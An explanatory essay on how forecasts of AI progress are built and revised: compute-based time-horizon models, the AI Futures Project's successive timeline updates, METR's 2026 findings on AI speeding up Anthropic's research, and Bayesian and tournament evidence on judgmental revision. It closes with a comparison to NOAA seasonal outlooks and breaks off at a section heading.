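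They gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single slope to all 30 points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, leaving the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

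The line holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the evidence comes from only two families of non-reasoning models. Other theories could also explain a constant slope. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, partly because a curve with a declining slope fitted slightly better (R² = 0.972).

They projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons by dividing its past growth by the past growth of the company's research compute, then multiplying the result by the projected growth of compute. This method didn't require separate estimates of g, λ and β. To project compute, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030 and assumed that spending would keep growing at the final year's rate after that. They also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate.

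On this path, the delay to a one-month horizon is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon has further to grow, and more of the growth happens after compute growth has slowed. If progress continues at full pace for two years and then at half pace, a milestone that was four years away on the old trend will take six years, and one that was six years away will take ten. For the same reason, delays grow if the response to compute is declining. With the curve that fitted slightly better, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

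### What changes when research labour is included

In this derivation, only experimental compute improves algorithms, so hiring more researchers or giving them better AI tools has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until a software feedback loop begins.

In an appendix they replace E with a combination of experimental compute and research labour, E^(1−α) × L^α. With α at about 0.67, the result becomes

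growth of Y = 0.454 × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of labour)

OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves and hiring continues at that pace, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute has grown much faster than staff and accounts for most of the total growth.

The difference could be much larger if AI systems did a growing share of the research. If compute growth halved from fivefold a year while AI assistance raised the growth of effective research labour from 1.6-fold to fivefold, the horizon's growth would fall by only 14%.

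### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a model in December 2025 that does include a software feedback loop. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and Brendan Halstead added his own forecasts in August 2026. Each forecaster sets the ranges he considers plausible for the model's parameters, runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and adjusts the result for anything he thinks the model leaves out.

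The first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company will actually face that choice. A reader objected that people could not settle a dispute about whether AI had reached the milestone, and the group agreed but knew of no better definition. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all AI research without people.

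In the original version, each forecaster guessed how long a METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model converted this into the required effective compute. How fast software improves depends on coding labour, experimental compute and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better software increases effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research.

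The loop doesn't necessarily make each doubling of the AI speed-up faster than the last. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, and with improvements in research taste as the only source of progress, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but the doublings came faster and faster in 38% of the simulations.

The medians for the Automated Coder, including each forecaster's own adjustments, have moved as follows:

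| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April post puts the December medians slightly earlier, at late 2029 and early 2032.

### December 2025: a change of structure

The new model gave much later dates than the old one. At Lifland's median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the delay into four parts:

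| What changed | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI assistance before full automation | About 2 years | Structure, including a bug |
| Experimental compute added as an input to research | About 1 year | Structure |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | About 1 year | Inputs |
| New parameter estimates | About 1 year | Parameters, partly from new data |

Most of the delay came from correcting the model. Only 0.6 years of it came from new measurements of AI capability, which showed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier parameters implied.

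The largest correction concerned diminishing returns. In the old model, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the equation for A above, a single doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, because the remaining ideas get harder to find. Progress stays faster only if effort keeps growing faster. The old model also assumed too large a speed-up from AI systems between the present and the superhuman coder. A bug caused about half of that error, and the rest came from an optimistic choice of formula.

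Other structural choices could have moved the date just as far. The model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, on the grounds that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo replaced this with ordinary exponential growth, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. A doubling time of four months, closer to the recent trend, brought it back to 2030.

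### April 2026: new data on a new scale

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates in the other direction without changing the model's structure. It added time horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that began in 2024. METR's new task suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR attributes this to a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

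Both changes affected the same parameter, the current doubling time of the horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland his to 4.5, partly because of another look at older data. The update doesn't show how much of this came from new AI models and how much from the new task suite. Running the forecasting model twice, first with the new AI models' scores on the old suite and then with their scores on the new one, would have separated the two effects.

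Kokotajlo changed a second parameter because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered his estimate to one year. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his total revision. He had no measurement to base the one-year estimate on, since nobody has observed what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

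In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland separated such effects by starting from Kokotajlo's parameters and replacing them with his own one at a time. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date from June to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 years moved it to December 2029, within a month of the result from Lifland's full set of parameters. These two parameters therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the dates their models produce.

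The second step also shows how strongly the result depends on the assumption of accelerating growth. Going from 1 year to 125 takes seven doublings, or 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model, this takes only 14 months because the later doublings are faster. If forecasters expected steady exponential growth instead, their dates would depend far more on the required horizon, which is the parameter they know least about.

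### August 2026: two more anchors

The forecasters had become dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knew which value to aim for, or whether any finite value would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, called anchors.

The one they trust most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one:

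u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the present uplift and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

Uplift has a clearer target than the time horizon, but its present value is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because a METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 and probably understated the effect. An internal survey at Anthropic gave 4. With the other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 in September 2027.

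The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave an uplift of 1.25 for one model and 4 for another seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the first figure is the median for a group of heavy users, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The later model was also above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who expected slower growth.

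The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extend this relation and guess the company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it depends on prices and on how much compute the company reserves for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected that pace to slow and put current growth at five to seven times a year.

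All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and used the same projections of compute and labour. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

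The model now also includes the time developers need to train a new AI system before they can benefit from better software, which makes very rapid progress after the Automated Coder less likely. The forecasters corrected an approximation that had double-counted some of AI's contribution and made the dates too early. New data played a smaller part than the structural changes, although an unpublished test of research taste led Lifland to raise two parameters. The forecasts now apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. Some forecasters had already assumed this without saying so, which makes the April and August medians harder to compare.

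Halstead noted that the group had not updated the projections of compute and staff since December, even though he now expected more spending on data centres. A model of the drivers is most useful when there is news about inputs, yet neither revision between December and August came from a new projection of compute.

### Adjusting for errors in the model

None of the forecasters treats the model's output as his final forecast. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model had no separate term for data and assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms. He thought that data might hold progress back, especially where synthetic data is a poor substitute. He also allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. He had made a similar allowance with the previous model, choosing 2030 when that model's output was December 2028, and by December 2025 he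 thought the later date had been closer to the truth.

Kokotajlo also added a year in December, but in August he moved the model's dates only one month earlier. Halstead thought the August model was too confident, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He also gave a 25% chance that the later stages would take at least six months, however fast they went in the simulation, because real research has more steps than the model does.

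Most of these adjustments moved the forecast dates later. That is reasonable if unknown errors are usually forgotten obstacles, such as the training time that the model left out until August. But a forecaster can also underestimate how much an input contributes, and the next surprise came from such an underestimate.

### November 2026: faster progress than the model allowed

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 on its own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic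 on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it has lasted.

If METR is right, progress at Anthropic is no longer proportional to compute growth. That would put the company outside the range where Whitfill and colleagues expect their result to apply.

Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was now making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly what remains after counting 80% of METR's excess. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the fastest of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

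The forecasters kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later because those simulations were accelerating more slowly. A simpler extrapolation of research taste, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone to arrive in 2027 if nobody slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

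This revision came mainly from new data, but filtering simulations to match data is risky when the model gave that data such a low probability. Fewer than 400 of a batch of 10,000 simulations would have been fast enough to match the November figure, and these depend on extreme combinations of parameters. If the model omits the real cause of the speed-up, they match the figure by accident and may be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

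The data are also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR warned that the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees' informal estimates of their own speed-up ran as high as twelvefold, but METR considered them very weak evidence. The August forecasts had relied partly on surveys of the same kind.

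Reactions depended largely on whether people expected the acceleration to continue. Cotra (2026) found in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

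Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal data show that the length of real research tasks its AI can complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns another company and tasks with clear right answers. But the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are defined by how well AI does a company's actual work, so if the gap Naam describes persists, a requirement based on benchmark scores will make the model predict both milestones too early.

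## Revising probabilities by judgment

A judgmental forecaster personally decides how much weight to give evidence such as METR's findings about Anthropic and Naam's argument about OpenAI, then changes a probability by as much as the evidence seems to justify. None of the models above can be used to determine those weights.

The main argument for judgment is that no model contains everything a well-informed person knows. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised his forecast because of benchmark scores, how AI systems did on software projects he had given them, and an expected increase in training compute. A modeller would need a separate term for each kind of evidence, and would often lack the data to estimate its coefficient. Forecasters can also use judgment to allow for the possibility that all the available models are wrong, as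 Lifland and Halstead did when they adjusted their own model's output.

Good judgment is partly a lasting skill. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and found a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. But most of the questions closed within about three months, so this is weak evidence that anyone can forecast AI in 2035.

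The drawback of revising by judgment is that nobody can change one input and rerun the forecast, as Lifland did with Kokotajlo's parameters. Greenblatt warned that his 2026 numbers were unstable because another week of thought had changed them.

### Weighing two trends

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision when a forecaster suspects that the trend has changed. It works on odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

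odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the trend has changed than if it hasn't. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the trend has changed, which is odds of 0.25. If new scores are three times more likely under a new trend, the odds rise to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability rises to 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

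Suppose also that a milestone has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 on the old trend and a 60% chance on the new one. The forecast is a mixture of the two:

- before the scores: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 15% = 24%
- after the scores: 0.43 × 60% + 0.57 × 15% = 34%

Evidence that triples the odds of a break in the trend therefore raises the forecast by only ten percentage points. Even certainty that the trend has broken would not raise the forecast above 60%, so a forecaster who thinks 60% is too low disagrees about what the new trend implies.

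Another result that is three times as likely under a new trend as under the old one would raise the forecast to 46%, but only if its errors were independent of the first result's. The errors in the ECI and METR's time horizon aren't independent of each other, so a forecaster who has already counted one of them should raise the forecast much less for the other.

Averaging the two growth rates instead of the two probabilities is a mistake. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings of the time horizon away, and each doubling takes seven months on the old trend and four on the new. The milestone would arrive in 70 months on the old trend or 40 on the new. A forecaster who averaged the rates, with a weight of 57% on the old and 43% on the new, would expect it in 53 months and confidently predict arrival within five years. But the probability of that is only 43%, because it happens only if the trend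 has changed.

### Why the direction of a revision should be unpredictable

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month already has a reason to raise it today. A rational forecast therefore equals the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by how likely each one is.

In the example, suppose the scores had a 60% chance of appearing if the trend had changed and a 20% chance if it hadn't, which made their overall chance 28%. If they had not appeared, the probability that the trend had changed would have fallen to 11% and the milestone forecast to 20%. The forecast therefore had a 28% chance of rising by about ten points and a 72% chance of falling by four. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero, so nobody could have gained by revising the forecast early, even though it was more likely to fall than rise.

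Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test on this principle. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest when the probability p is 50%, and movement as the square of each change in p. If p′ is the next forecast and its average is p, then

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′)

so expected squared movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Over the whole life of a question that eventually gets an answer, expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start.

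Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone watching two fair coin tosses, who gives two heads a 25% chance. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, and the squares of those two changes add up to a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. A forecaster whose movement is usually larger than this keeps changing their mind without learning much, while one whose movement is usually smaller becomes confident without enough evidence.

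The test has little power against a single forecaster. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has a less than 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.69 of movement, but reaching that threshold would take about 67 revisions of 20 points each. A forecaster can never fail the test by moving too little on a single question. The test also works only for forecasts stated as probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that there is no limit on movement for a forecaster who reports only the expected value of a quantity, because that value doesn't reveal how uncertain the forecaster was. A median date has the same weakness, so the test can't show whether the AI Futures Project has moved its medians too much.

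In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. In sports betting markets, the two were almost equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

### Repeated revisions in one direction

A forecast of whether something will happen by a fixed date normally falls each year until the event happens or the date passes. Critics often mistake this run of downward revisions for proof that the forecaster is slow to learn. Suppose a milestone has a 24% chance of arriving within four years, and has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If it doesn't arrive, the forecast should fall to 19% after one year, then 13%, 7% and finally 0%. About three times out of four, the forecaster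 will correctly revise downward every year. The chance each year that the milestone arrives and the forecast jumps to 100% balances these small declines.

Under the same assumption, the median date is always ten years away, so each year without the milestone moves it a year later.

Hindsight also creates runs of revisions in the same direction. If a trend has changed, a rational forecaster who initially put the probability of a change at 20% will move towards 100% as the evidence comes in, mostly through upward revisions. The direction will seem obvious to anyone who knows the outcome, but the forecaster could not have known it in advance.

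A run of revisions in the same direction is evidence of slow learning if someone could have predicted it at the time. The best sign would be that upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions across many unrelated questions, which would mean that forecasters underreact to each piece of news at first. Augenblick and Rabin's test is poorly suited to finding this because it looks for forecasts that drift back towards 50%. AI forecasting also offers few unrelated questions. A hundred people who bring their dates forward after the same report provide little more evidence about whether revisions are rational than one person does.

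### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov and colleagues studied a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, funded by an American intelligence research agency. Their analysis covers 481 questions, such as whether a head of state would leave office by a given date. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time, and the organisers scored each day's forecast with the Brier score, 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

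The average forecaster made one revision per question and moved by 20 percentage points. Atanasov and colleagues sorted people by how often and how far they revised on one set of questions, then compared their Brier scores on another set:

| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| **Infrequent** | 0.394 | 0.432 |

People who revised their forecasts frequently were no more accurate than others at the start but much more accurate by the end, and they also read more of the news. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct. Restating an old forecast without changing it was associated with slightly worse scores.

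Forecasters need not hold their revisions down. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each revision up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores as much as 4% worse, while revisions 20% to 30% larger improved them by about 0.3%. About two-thirds of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions.

That and Augenblick and Rabin's finding of too much movement, which came from overlapping data, can both be true, because a person can revise a forecast too often and still finish too close to the original. Someone who goes from 40% to 60%, back to 40% and up to 60% again has moved three times but ended only 20 points from the start.

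Another possible explanation is that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in experiments and market data. A forecaster with both habits would revise too much after every new benchmark score and too little when a driver of progress changed.

### When a driver changes abruptly

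Atanasov and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, which release a few highly informative results. They think it unlikely that more sudden political changes would have reversed the pattern, because the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Forecasters who made smaller revisions were also more accurate on the questions where the status quo changed.

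This is some reassurance, but an outcome can change while its causes stay the same. For example, a government can fall after months of gradual decline that forecasters could follow. When a driver of AI progress changes, the relation between past and future results may change for every forecast at once, and no tournament question closes soon enough for forecasters to learn of their mistake.

Strong evidence calls for a large revision. In the earlier example, suppose the news had been 30 times as likely under a new trend as under the old one, perhaps because a law had capped training compute or a developer had opened its records to outsiders. The probability of a break would rise from 20% to 88%, and the milestone forecast from 24% to 55%. The tournament's elite "superforecasters" moved by 11 percentage points on average. A forecaster who moved only that far would stop at 35% and add about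 0.08 to the expected Brier score, more than half the gap between the best and worst groups in the table.

Frequent revision still helps, because most changes of trend become visible gradually as scores accumulate. A good starting forecast also helps. A forecaster who had given the break a 50% chance would have started at 37.5% and moved to 59% on the same evidence, a revision of 21 points instead of 31. Small revisions after a break are a good sign only if the forecaster had expected breaks.

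### A panel that moved slightly

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the spring of 2026, it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

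Some individual answers changed more than these averages, in both directions. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their old answer, but 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Participants had seen the same nine months of AI progress but disagreed about whether it made AI's eventual importance greater or smaller.

The institute compared the same 264 experts and superforecasters on both dates, so a change in who took part can't explain the result. Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus combine forecasts from whoever takes part, so the combined forecast can change when different people join, even if nobody has changed their mind. A change counts as a forecast revision only if the same people made both forecasts.

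The panel also gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. It did not present this question as a repeat of an earlier one, so readers can't tell from the answer whether the panel had changed its forecast. The institute's next survey, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was about risks, often under stated scenarios of AI progress.

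The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon needed revising almost immediately. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year.

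The experts' median forecasts also fit together poorly. They put the horizon at 3.4 hours in 2026 and 8 hours in 2030. That increase is 1.2 doublings, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take two and a half years or more, compared with about four months on the recent trend. The medians don't have to match any one expert's view, and an expert might have expected a sharp slowdown. But anyone who revised the 2026 figure after the Mythos result had reason to revise the 2030 date too.

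### Greenblatt's forecasts for the end of 2028

Greenblatt has published three estimates of the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by a particular date. He describes full automation as the point at which firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%.

| When he held the forecast | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% |
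| August 2025 | about 15% |
| Early 2026 | about 26% |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, explained the first change. At the start of the year he had thought that much more reinforcement learning might raise the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than in 2024, but the data were also consistent with a single jump in the spring followed by ordinary progress.

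He then reasoned through the remaining steps. He gave AI about a 25% chance of completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, since that would require the horizon to double every 96 days. He thought automating research engineering would probably take well over another year, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. All of these steps would happen before 2029 only if several went unusually fast.

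Greenblatt lowered his forecast for the start of 2033 by much less, from 50% to 45%. Steady, fast progress in 2025 made an early plateau less likely, which partly offset the disappointment for later dates. The same news can therefore justify revisions of different sizes for different dates, and could even justify raising some forecasts while lowering others.

Greenblatt next revised his forecast upward, giving a headline figure of just under 30% in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026; SWE stands for software engineering). Part of the apparent increase came from a looser definition. The headline figure was for "parity", when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave 26% for full automation, so the like-for-like increase was 11 points.

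Several new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had beaten his expectations. He thought the first few were only weak evidence, because some models will always be better than expected, but more followed. He had also set up AI systems to work on two very large software projects, and they completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' progress, or a little over a week's, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

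His forecast is now close to where it started, although he has much more evidence. His uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), is slightly higher than at the beginning, and his total movement, the sum of the squared changes in his forecast, is about 0.02. He might have overreacted to GPT-5, or the evidence might have pointed one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, so distinguishing these explanations would take more than a hundred records like his. The reversal does rule out a steady drift in one direction.

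### News about a driver and news about how to read it

Some of Greenblatt's reasons concerned the drivers themselves. He expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, which would make progress faster that year than in 2025. He also expected compute growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits. Such news changes a driver's path, and its effect on the forecast depends on how long the new path lasts.

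Other reasons concerned what existing measurements mean. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. AI systems can write their own tests for such work and keep correcting mistakes until the tests pass. A larger gap than expected doesn't by itself show that AI is improving faster, since last year's systems may have had much of the same advantage. But Greenblatt had separate reasons to think that horizons on these tasks were also growing unusually fast.

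A forecaster can separate the two kinds of news by asking whether a new result changes the estimate of what last year's systems could do. If it does, the forecaster should also reinterpret the old scores, as after a change in METR's task suite. The question applies to disappointing results too. One reader suggested to Greenblatt that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. If so, GPT-5's score was poor evidence about what the available compute and algorithms could achieve, and Greenblatt should have lowered his forecast by less.

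Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relied on both kinds of news when he moved his expected date for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he cited mathematical results that seemed creative and a new benchmark, TasteVal, on which AI's "experimental research taste" had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model beat a human baseline drawn from 24 experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. The benchmark bears directly on Greenblatt's early 2026 forecast, which said that AI's taste was improving slowly and was at least several years from matching that of the best researchers. However, TasteVal covers only designing experiments and interpreting results on eight tasks, not choosing which problems to study.

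METR's November report on Anthropic prompted much larger revisions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Zvi argues that anyone who changed their mind a great deal had made a mistake beforehand, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. That is a fair criticism of people who overlooked the estimate, but a weaker one of those who discounted it because it came from a company assessing itself. METR's investigation also gave the second group evidence about how far to trust Anthropic's figures, so they should discount the next one less.

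## How seasonal weather outlooks are revised

Weather services revise their seasonal outlooks on dates set in advance, whereas judgmental forecasters such as Greenblatt usually publish a revision when news persuades them to. A seasonal outlook gives the chances that a coming three-month period will be warmer, cooler, wetter or drier than usual. Slow changes in the ocean shift the odds for a whole season, so these outlooks are possible even though nobody can forecast a particular day's weather that far ahead.

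The most important of these changes is El Niño, a warming of the central and eastern Pacific near the equator that returns every few years and alters winds and rainfall around the world. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Like compute in AI forecasting, El Niño affects the outcome, and forecasters can measure it separately. The US Climate Prediction Center, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), forecasts El Niño and uses the result in its outlooks for temperature, rainfall and hurricanes.

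### From past seasons to a probability

The Climate Prediction Center sorts the seasons of a 30-year reference period into three equal groups: below, near and above normal. Without further information, each category has a 33.3% chance, and forecasters mark the area "equal chances" on their map. According to the Center's *Long-lead Forecast Tool Discussion and Analysis*, if evidence leads forecasters to raise the chance of an above-normal season by 20 points, they take those points from the below-normal category, which leaves 53.3% for above normal, 33.3% for near normal and 13.3% for below normal. If they raise it by 40 points, the below-normal category drops only to 3.3%, and the rest comes from the near-normal category. The Center acknowledges that this method is only a crude approximation for large shifts.

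The simplest evidence comes from earlier El Niño years. Forecasters count how often each category occurred in them and allow for the chance that El Niño won't develop. A simple way to do this is

chance of a wet winter = q × f + (1 − q) × 1/3

where q is the probability of El Niño and f is the share of past El Niño winters that were wet. If f is 60%, raising q from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a wet winter from 47% to 57%.

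The Center also uses statistical methods to find patterns in ocean temperature and air pressure that have tended to precede particular kinds of season. One of them, canonical correlation analysis, is linear, so doubling the strength of an El Niño doubles its predicted effect.

Dynamical models use the laws of physics to calculate how the ocean and atmosphere will develop. Small errors in the starting conditions grow, so forecasters run each model many times with slightly different starting conditions. The North American Multi-Model Ensemble combines roughly 100 runs from several models. The share of runs that end in each category gives the probability of that category.

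These models have persistent errors, such as running too cold in one region. To measure the errors, modellers make hindcasts, which means that they run today's model on past seasons using only what was known before each season began. They can then correct the mean and the spread of a new forecast:

corrected forecast = observed mean + (observed spread / model spread) × (forecast − model mean)

Suppose a model's hindcasts averaged 12°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, while the observed seasons averaged 13°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. A new forecast of 15°C is 1.5 standard deviations above the hindcast average, so the corrected forecast is 1.5 observed standard deviations above the observed average, or 14.5°C. Hindcasts also show where a model has no skill, and the Center gives its forecasters a version of the forecast with those areas masked.

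The Center then combines many of these tools, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate. If three tools with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% put the chance of a warm season at 60%, 45% and 33%, the combined chance is about 50%. The National Weather Service's *Extended Range Forecast (ERF) Tool Summary* describes this combination as the forecasters' starting point, which they can adjust using their judgment.

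In August 2026 the forecaster Scott Handel had to weigh a very strong El Niño against a warming trend. In the Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026), he relied mostly on the trend for autumn temperatures, because even strong El Niños have had only weak effects on them. Autumns during the most similar past El Niños ranged from cold in the eastern half of the country to warm almost coast to coast. He gave El Niño much more weight in the winter forecast and returned to the trend for the following summer.

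The Center publishes these outlooks once a month for 13 overlapping three-month periods, so each season gets 13 successive forecasts over a year. Handel's text gave 17 September as the date when the next set would replace his. The forecasters may explain what has changed since the previous month. In the *Prognostic Discussion of Outlooks* for the summer of 2025, when there was no El Niño or La Niña, they described the changes as minor and attributed them mainly to recent rainfall and to model runs that started closer to the season.

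### El Niño and the spring barrier

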